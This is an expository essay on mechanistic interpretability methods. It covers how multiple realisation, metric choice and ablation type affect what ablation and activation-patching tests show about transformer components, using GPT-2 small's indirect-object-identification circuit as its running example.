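# Multiple realisation and the validity of ablation and activation-patching tests in neural network interpretability

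## What is claimed when an internal representation is said to explain an output?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Its results are usually claims about some internal part, for example, that a group of neurons represents the city named in a question and that the model gives the right country because of this representation. Researchers test such claims by removing the part's contribution (ablation) or by replacing the part's state with the one it had on another input (activation patching). They then check whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

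Researchers who ablate part of a neural network to learn what it does reason much like a biologist who knocks out a gene, and they run the same risk. The organism may have another way of doing what the gene did, and several parts of a network, or several quite different computations, may be able to perform one function. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. How much it weakens a test depends on what the test is meant to establish, and "this representation explains that output" can mean at least four things.

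### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the vector that runs through the layers at each token position the residual stream. Each layer holds an attention module and an MLP block, and both read from the stream and add their results back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

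$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since every part only adds to the stream, its final state is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have added. This makes it easy for a researcher to remove or replace one term of the sum and then run the rest of the network.

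An attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions up to that point (how much it "attends" to each) and writes a weighted mixture of information from them into the stream. Heads thus carry information from one position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the stream's vector into a longer list of neuron values, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original length.

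A component is any part of the network on which one can intervene, whether or not an engineer designed it as a unit, and its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for a direction instead, which is a particular combination of many neurons' values. The length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly a concept is present. Several directions together span a subspace. Researchers disagree about how far single neurons suffice, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire which argues that many neurons are interpretable on their own. Single neurons also suit some parts of the network better than others. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes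 the neuron a natural unit. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the coordinate axes, and a rotated set of axes would describe the same computation equally well.

The components of a network form a graph, with an arrow wherever one component passes information to another. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers claim performs a given task.

The most familiar such task is a small grammatical one called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of the names as the giver. The model has to produce the other name, the indirect object, which is "Mary" in this example. They generated the sentences from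 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. Logits are the raw scores a model assigns to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of $d$ corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^d$, so 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words could also follow. The logit difference ignores those words and isolates the choice between the two names, so it stays the same if an intervention makes both names less likely in equal proportion.

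### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, at the last word of an IOI sentence, whose value depends on which name occurred twice. She reports that this direction represents the repeated name and explains why the model answers "Mary". Her explanation combines four claims of different strengths, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

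The weakest claim is decodability, which means that an observer can recover the repeated name from the state. Researchers establish this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to reconstructing a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might succeed, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The place where a property decodes best can also be a bad guide to where it affects the output. In the experiments of *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue in the prompt changed the models' decisions, and a reconstruction test scored highest at layer 3. The paper attributes this to the network having transformed the cue least in early layers and near the cue's own tokens, which doesn't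 show where the model uses it.

A claim of effect is that changing the state changes the output. Millière and Buckner use the interventionist account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that neither effect nor decodability guarantees the other in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the tokens covering the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

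A stronger claim is that the model uses a state as a representation of the named content. This can be false even when the content can be decoded from the state and the state affects the output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto used only to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets and helps dry the floor, but that information plays no part in the drying. Similarly, an attention head can affect a language model's output without the model using the information the head encodes. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average activation as a constant offset, in which case setting the head to zero could harm the output whatever the head encodes. The result of an ablation test can therefore depend on the method. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting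 neurons to zero and resampling their values (replacing them with values from other inputs) led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

Combining weaker kinds of evidence does not establish that a representation explains an output. *What Would Falsify It?* localised structure related to its cue, recovered it, and changed explanations by patching in states from other runs. Each result looked like evidence of use, but each failed the control designed for it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly concludes that an attention head may be important to a behaviour, decodable, and reversible in its ablation effects, but still not deserve a semantic label until it has passed an intervention matched to that label.

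The strongest claim is that an internal state is *the* mechanism behind an output. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Calling one direction the mechanism therefore implies that it is the part of that organisation that matters, and that no other part plays the same role. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that its success does not make it the only or the complete representation of refusal. Other structures with a causal role may remain undiscovered. The vocabulary makes it easy to move from a weaker claim to this stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities,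 under different interventions, across papers, and asks researchers to specify the exact quantity that their method estimates.

### When does a state represent something?

The claim of use leans on the word "represents", and machine learning has a thin sense of it in which any internal state of a model is a representation. On that sense the claim is trivially true. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a sense that can carry an explanation, one on which it follows that the system would have failed at the task had it not represented the property. Harding divides a network at some chosen point. The upstream part turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the downstream part turns $h(s)$ into an output. The pattern of activations over the inputs of a task represents a property $Z$ if three conditions hold:

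- Information: the activations carry information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get $Z$ wrong on some input.

The information condition is easy to meet. Yetman defines a similar condition using mutual information, $I(R,Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$, the amount by which knowing the state $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$, and requires only that it exceed zero. If the two names in an IOI sentence are equally likely to be the repeated one, the uncertainty is one bit. A state that always identifies the repeated name carries the whole bit. A two-valued state that matches the truth 60% of the time carries about 0.03 of a bit, which would be enough to pass.

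To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an earlier language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if an internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. On Harding's account, such a state is incorrect because the downstream part of the model processes the input as though it had a property it lacks. A similar error in IOI would be that the state that normally accompanies a repeated "John" occurs on a sentence that repeats "Mary", and the model answers "Mary". Someone who thinks the state represents the repeated name can explain this error by saying that the model represented "John" as the repeated name when it was "Mary".

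Philosophers disagree about the conditions under which an internal state counts as a representation. Harding offers a set of conditions as building blocks for a theory, but declines to call them strictly necessary and sufficient. Yetman gives four conditions that are meant to be jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether they are necessary: the state carries information about a feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature; and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Misrepresentation is not among them. The behaviour does not have to succeed, since a walker who consistently gets lost by holding a map of Toronto the wrong way round is still using the map. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers Harding's third condition redundant for its own purposes.

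The possibility of error is still a useful condition for anyone designing an experiment. If a representation only has to carry information and be used, it is unclear what should happen when a researcher alters the state. If the representation can also be wrong, the claim predicts that inserting the wrong content should produce the particular error which that content implies, not just a worse output.

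### One function, several realisers

Even a state that meets all these conditions may not be the only one that does. This idea goes back to an argument about pain in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), a reprint of a 1967 paper. Putnam argued against the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Defenders of that view would have to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all have when in pain and that no creature incapable of pain could have, and then do the same for every other psychological state. A single psychological state, such as hunger, with different physical bases in the octopus and the mammal would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists, but treated the question as empirical. He granted that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and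 mammals, which are nearly identical though they develop from different kinds of cells.

The cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS defines multiple realisability as one cognitive kind having, actually or possibly, more than one relevantly different physical realiser. A proposed case can therefore fail because the function is not really the same, or because the realisers are not relevantly different. Sceptics raise both objections to a well-known experiment in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex and the animals could still see to some extent. They reply that these ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that the auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Both objections also apply to neural networks, where "the same function" might mean giving the same answer, or giving it with the same logit difference on every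 sentence.

Biologists distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, a distinction philosophers usually leave out. In the technical sense given in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), redundancy means that interchangeable elements carry the same function and none of them does anything the others do not. Degeneracy, as Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined it in 2001, means that structurally different elements perform the same function. A spare tyre of the same make is redundant, while a bus pass that gets the driver to work when the car breaks down is closer to degeneracy. Researchers often call both redundancy. The sensorimotor paper criticises this usage in its own field, and it also occurs in interpretability, where Wang and colleagues describe as "redundant" some heads that behave quite differently from one another in normal operation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026)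 explicitly links interpretability to Edelman and Gally's notion of degeneracy.

In a network, the realiser of a function is the set of components and states that carries it out on a given occasion. Multiple realisation means that one function has, or can have, different realisers. This definition includes exact copies as well as different structures, as it should for ablation tests, because either can hide the effect of removing a part. Copies still agree when the inputs change, but different structures may produce different outputs on inputs unlike those on which researchers found them. The sensorimotor paper therefore requires researchers not only to list solutions that produce the same behaviour, but also to characterise their internal organisation and test them in contexts for which they were not selected.

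Multiple realisation can arise in a network in four ways, and a fifth situation resembles it closely enough to cause confusion.

Different networks may do the same thing by different means. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes an example from Eve Marder's work, in which two simulated neuronal networks with completely distinct ion-channel and synapse properties produce the same rhythm. For artificial networks, Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that separately trained models converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, the claim that their internal representations converge too. Attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support the weak version, but the evidence for the strong version has proved fragile. This undermines generalising an ablation result from one network to another, though not the result within the original network.

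One network may also use different realisers for different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites tracing work on IOI in which the same head keeps its broad role of moving the name to the output but carries entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates. Averaging over all templates would hide these differences and show a single stable head.

Several parts of a model may be active at once on the same input. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small, which they named Name Mover Heads, that attend to the right name and copy it towards the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a larger case in Llama-2 7B. When that model reasons in steps, parallel pathways write the answer into the residual stream together, and each collects it from a different part of the text: the question, the worked examples, or the reasoning so far. Knowing that all the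 parts are active is not enough to tell whether any one of them would be sufficient alone or each supplies a share.

GPT-2 small also contains what Wang and colleagues call Backup Name Mover Heads, which do not normally move the right name to the output but start doing so when an experimenter knocks out the regular heads. The definition covers them only because it says "able to", since they do not realise the function on an undisturbed run. A researcher who only observes the intact model will miss them, but ablating the regular heads changes how the network under study works.

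In the remaining case, two accounts describe the same activity in the same part of the network. Putnam noted in passing that one physical system can realise many different abstract machines at once, each relative to its own description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the finding that one circuit can have several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits. The choice of units adds to the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the number of features found by automatic extraction methods depends on the experimenter's settings, with no principled basis for preferring one division, and argues that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic.

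For example, Wang and colleagues state the rule for solving the IOI task in two ways. The first is to name the person who is not the subject of the last clause, and the second is to discard every name that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The rules give the same answer on every sentence in their dataset, so a state that tracks "the repeated name" there also tracks "the subject of the last clause". The rules differ on "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", where the first eliminates Alice and the second eliminates nobody.

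This is underdetermination of the description, not strictly multiple realisation. In multiple realisation, different realisers perform the same function, whereas here people ascribe different functions or algorithms to the same realiser, with identical activations. A researcher who suspects a second realiser can search for it and remove both, but a second description has no parts of its own to remove. To decide between two descriptions, the researcher needs an input or intervention for which they predict different results. For some pairs, such as the same residual-stream activity written in two sets of axes, none exists.

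## How do ablation and activation patching work?

The basic intervention on a network is a hard intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines as replacing the function that computes a variable with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. A researcher can do this exactly in a neural network by running the model up to the chosen component, overwriting that component's activation, and letting all later components compute as usual from the new value. Methods differ mainly in which value they write and which run they write it into, and both choices can change what a researcher concludes about the component.

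### Three runs

Activation patching, which researchers also call causal tracing or an interchange intervention, starts with two prompts that match token for token except in the respect under study. For the IOI task, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The right answer then changes from "Mary" to "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the test as three runs of the model:

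1. Clean run: run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run.

If the model prefers "John" in the second run and "Mary" in the third, the patched activation caused the change. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every component of a given type, such as all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, and plot the effects. The input whose run they alter is called the base, and the input that supplies the replacement activation is called the source. Here, the corrupted prompt is the base and the clean prompt is the source.

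The component can also be a single direction in the residual stream. If $v$ is a vector of length one along that direction, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

which gives the base run the source's value along $v$ and keeps the rest of the base state.

The size of the change is the component's indirect effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for dividing an input's effect on an outcome among the routes by which it travels. Write $Y(x, a)$ for the output metric when the model runs on input $x$ with the component's activation fixed at $a$, and $a(x)$ for the activation the component naturally takes on $x$. Then

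$$\text{IE} = Y\big(x_{\text{base}},\, a(x_{\text{source}})\big) - Y\big(x_{\text{base}},\, a(x_{\text{base}})\big)$$

The input tokens stay the same in both terms, so the difference captures only what passes through this component. Because some pairs of prompts differ more in their outputs than others, researchers often divide the effect by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The result is the normalised recovery:

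$$R = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the metric is the logit difference in favour of "Mary", and its value is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The indirect effect is 2.5 − (−2.0) = 4.5, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4.0 − (−2.0) = 6.0, and the recovery is 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75.

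### What a recovery of 0.75 means

On this pair of prompts and by this metric, replacing one activation moved the output three quarters of the way from the corrupted result to the clean one. This does not mean that the component is responsible for 75% of the result, since the scores of different components need not add up to 1. A late component's clean activation depends on the components before it, so patching it also carries over their effects. In the extreme case, a researcher who overwrites the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer will get a recovery of exactly 1 on any task but learn nothing about the mechanism. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats activation patching as a way to find where information becomes effective during a run, which may not be where the model's parameters produce it.

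Patching components one at a time can also miss their combined effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one by one.

A patch can also raise the recovery score without restoring the right content. If a patch merely damages the model so that it no longer prefers either name, the logit difference rises from −2.0 to 0. This counts as a recovery of 0.33, although the patch has restored no information about the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive and advise researchers to check the two logits separately.

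The measured recovery also depends on the metric. If the two names were the only possible next words, the logit differences in the example would give "Mary" probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92%. The recovery is then 0.93 when measured in probability, and 1 when measured by whether the model picks the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a given contribution shifts the logits by roughly the same amount whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

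Recovery becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a closely related score on single sentences, where 0 means a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. One sentence scored 20, while most others built on the same template scored low. Such extreme scores usually came from sentences with a tiny denominator, even though the circuit's absolute error tended to be smaller on those sentences.

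For the same reason, it matters whether the effects are divided by the gaps before or after averaging. If one pair of prompts has a gap of 6.0 and an effect of 4.5, and another has a gap of 0.2 and an effect of 0.5, the average of the two recoveries is 1.63, but the average effect divided by the average gap is 0.81. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the published IOI circuit scored substantially higher by the first calculation than by the second, which Wang and colleagues had used. A few individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

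### Noising and denoising

Writing clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and writes in activations from the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain it. Sufficiency and necessity here both depend on the rest of the run. For example, activations that restore the answer for one corrupted prompt may not restore it for another that differs more from the clean prompt.

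Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the word embeddings breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still lacks the input from "Peace".

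A denoising test can therefore fail even when the patched component carries the relevant information. In the Nobel example, the head carries it, but the output doesn't change because the other half is missing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, leaves out this possibility when it says that if the patched output does not change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". Conversely, noising can miss both of two parts when either one alone would be enough.

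To test a whole circuit, researchers usually noise everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. This measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour under a stated ablation and metric. They can instead denoise the circuit's components in a corrupted run, but Miller and colleagues point out that this is a looser test, because the restored components can pass clean information along connections outside the proposed circuit.

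### What replaces the activation?

Ablation dispenses with the matched pair of prompts. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added a fourth version. Optimal ablation sets the component to whatever constant keeps the model's outputs closest, on average, to those of the intact model:

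$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

A made-up example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose an attention head's activation is a single number $a$, which is 5 when the sentence repeats "John" and 3 when it repeats "Mary", and the two kinds of sentence are equally common. Through later components, the head adds $2(a-4)$ to the logit difference in favour of "Mary". On the clean prompt, which repeats "John", it adds 2. The table gives the change in the logit difference under each replacement.

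| Replacement | Value written in | Change | Question the researcher is asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | What if the head wrote nothing? |
| Mean | 4 | −2 | What if it wrote its typical value? |
| Resample | 5 or 3 | 0 or −4 | What if it wrote its value for some other sentence? |
| Optimal | 4 | −2 | How well can the model do if the head carries no information about the sentence? |
| Patch from the corrupted prompt | 3 | −4 | What if the head responded as though "Mary" were the repeated name? |

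The zero ablation has by far the largest effect, but most of that comes from removing the constant offset of 4 that later components rely on, not from losing the repeated name. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled unless zero is a unit's resting value. Zero often is the resting value for features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

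Li and Janson describe the problem as a mixture of deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts false or incoherent information that misleads later components. In the made-up case, deletion accounts for 2 of the 10 points lost under zero ablation, and spoofing for the other 8. Li and Janson found a similar imbalance in real components when they ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. All four methods remove every trace of the particular input from the component, so the excess over optimal ablation must come from the replacement value, and the raw score would mostly measure spoofing rather than the component's importance.

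Optimal ablation can still preserve part of what a component contributes. Its constant is fitted to the task, so it can supply whatever is the same in all the task's sentences, such as a signal that the next word should be a name. Mean and resample ablation also preserve such shared signals. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model selects between the names.

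They also show that the "true" circuit can depend on this choice even in a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the connection appears essential. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and faulted three search algorithms, all based on resampling, for failing to recover it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and ran the searches on individual connections, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

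The choice of source prompt plays the same role in activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda give several source prompts for the base prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates components that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that track the landmark. Patching does not detect components that respond identically to the base and source prompts, even if the model cannot answer without them. A patching claim should therefore name the contrast as well as the component, as in "this head affects which landmark the model represents, given that it is completing an English sentence about a location".

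### Edges and paths

Overwriting a component's output changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes it for only one chosen component. Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to separate two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In the second, A affects the model's output directly, while B also receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A changes the model's output in both cases, but patching only the direct connection from A to the model's output has an effect only in the second.

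Researchers call components nodes and the connections between them edges. They can also patch complete paths from input to output, but Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this impractical.

Testing a circuit's nodes when the claim concerns its edges can make the circuit look much more accurate than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of evaluating the same circuits in the Pythia family of language models on a task of copying token sequences. One test keeps only the edges the search algorithm selected. The other keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge, including many that the algorithm rejected. The looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

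### Faster estimates and automatic searches

Measuring every edge exactly takes at least one extra run per edge and prompt, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes as an activation changes. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of the metric $L$ on the clean input:

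$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \big(a(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - a(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x_{\text{clean}})}{\partial a}$$

Scoring every edge takes two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the two activations. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this fails where the metric is locally flat, because the gradient is close to zero and the method underestimates an edge's effect even when patching it would change the output greatly. A variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, reduces the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* recommended the original technique for exploring a model and generating hypotheses, but did not claim that it was perfectly reliable.

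ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with all the model's edges and works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time. If the metric changes by less than a set tolerance, the algorithm leaves that edge ablated. The edges left at the end form the circuit. Each decision depends on the edges already removed, so when two edges can do the same job, the order of testing can determine which one remains.

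Edge-mask methods consider all the edges together. They give each edge a coefficient between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal activation with an ablated one:

$$\alpha\, a(x) + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{ablated}}$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the coefficients to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty discourages keeping edges. Li and Janson used a version of this method that samples the coefficients at random during training. Their IOI circuit had 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit that matched the intact model about equally well. All these methods take the metric and the ablation as given, so a better search can only find a circuit that is better by the standards the researcher chose.

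### How much do these choices change the results?

In the early 2020s, research groups mostly used their own ablation and patching procedures. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination of components, replacement values, token positions and patching direction.

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison in 2023, focusing on two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, as Meng and colleagues did in an influential study of factual recall, and the other replaces the key words with similar ones. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the middle MLP layers, around layer 16. The peak was far less visible with word replacement, and across settings it was two to five times higher with noise. The two methods also picked out different heads on the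 IOI task.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence suggests that noise disturbs the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean IOI sentences, the Name Mover Heads gave 0.58 of their attention on average to the right name. When they swapped the names, the heads kept this pattern but attended to the other name. Under noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally guide the Name Movers brought back the full logit difference after a name swap (recovery of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

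Zhang and Nanda also showed that patching can miss a component because of the metric used. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name. In the corrupted run, the right name's probability was already down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and measuring probability missed one of the two heads. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, found both. The results also depended on which word they corrupted. Changing the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the Name Mover Heads, while changing the first mention and the other name usually found all three.

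In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda drew on this experience to recommend using matched prompts over ablation, trying several of them, and comparing several metrics. Miller and colleagues then showed that the published score of the IOI circuit also depended on the method. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues tested edges at specific token positions, which they considered the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position lowered them further.

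Li and Janson found a similar dependence on the ablation method when they compared this hand-built circuit with the best circuits from their search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, so the hand-built one looked nearly as good as possible. Under the other ablations, searches found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, arguing that researchers chose the hand-built circuit with a thorough understanding of the model. But this supports optimal ablation only if the hand-built circuit is close to right, which is part of what these tests are supposed to establish.

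Later work has confirmed this sensitivity and identified sampling as a second source of doubt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that an indirect effect is exact for one pair of prompts, but claims about a task concern an average over many pairs. They computed exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, and these varied widely between sentences. Gradient estimates added further noise. Selecting a circuit from the scores amplified this noise, because a small change in an edge's score can push the edge over the threshold for inclusion. Drawing new data samples or changing the search settings often produced very different circuits.

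A change to the attribution method can reduce some of this instability. Wu and colleagues showed that EAP-IG applies an average gradient to the whole change in an activation, even when most of the change happened where the gradient was unusually high or low. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation over that same step. When they repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 sentences each, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those of EAP-IG, and often more. CEAP did not remove the differences between circuits found on differently worded versions of a task. Wu and colleagues attribute those differences to the models themselves.

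Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the more faithful one also reproduced the model's behaviour better on new prompts. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence, which compares the full distributions of predicted next tokens. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The circuit scored as more faithful did worse on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation. In those zero-ablation cases, it was worse by about 25 percentage points on average. No replacement method was the worst in every test. When they compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation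 only 3.9%.

These figures do not prove that resampling is the most accurate method. Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure behaviour on the new prompts, which gave faithfulness scores based on resampling an advantage. The errors that remain under resampling are harder to dismiss, because the same kind of intervention produced both rankings.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the replacement values that an isolated circuit receives from the rest of the network. The circuit's components recompute their activations from these values, so a circuit can score well because it works well with them. To test this, they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 misranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. They had chosen pairs that were persistently misranked, so the result shows that replacement values can cause the error, but not how often they do.

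## What results across different scenarios would show that a representation is relevant?

Ablation and activation patching test counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals. For two events c and e that both occurred, he defined e as causally dependent on c if e would not have occurred without c. Mueller observes that interpretability research generally takes this theory for granted. But one counterfactual supports only the claim that a state affects the output. To show that the model uses the state as a representation of particular content, a researcher needs a pattern of results over many inputs.

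### From one counterfactual to a pattern

Lewis decides whether an event e would have occurred without another event c by considering the possible situations without c that are most similar to the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that this normally means keeping the past unchanged until just before c, then letting events follow the laws of nature. A patch has the same structure, since it leaves everything before the altered activation unchanged.

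Keeping the past fixed matters when two events have a common cause. A low barometer reading and a storm both result from low air pressure, so they regularly occur together, but forcing the needle upwards would not stop the storm. Similarly, a network's state and its output can both depend on the prompt, which is one reason why being able to decode information from the state does not show that the state affects the output.

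Lewis used a barometer to illustrate a richer kind of dependence. A working barometer would give a different reading at each different pressure. He considered this kind of dependence, between large families of alternatives, characteristic of measurement, perception and control. Hitting the barometer with a hammer would also change the reading, but we could not learn from that what the barometer measures, and a zero ablation has the same limitation.

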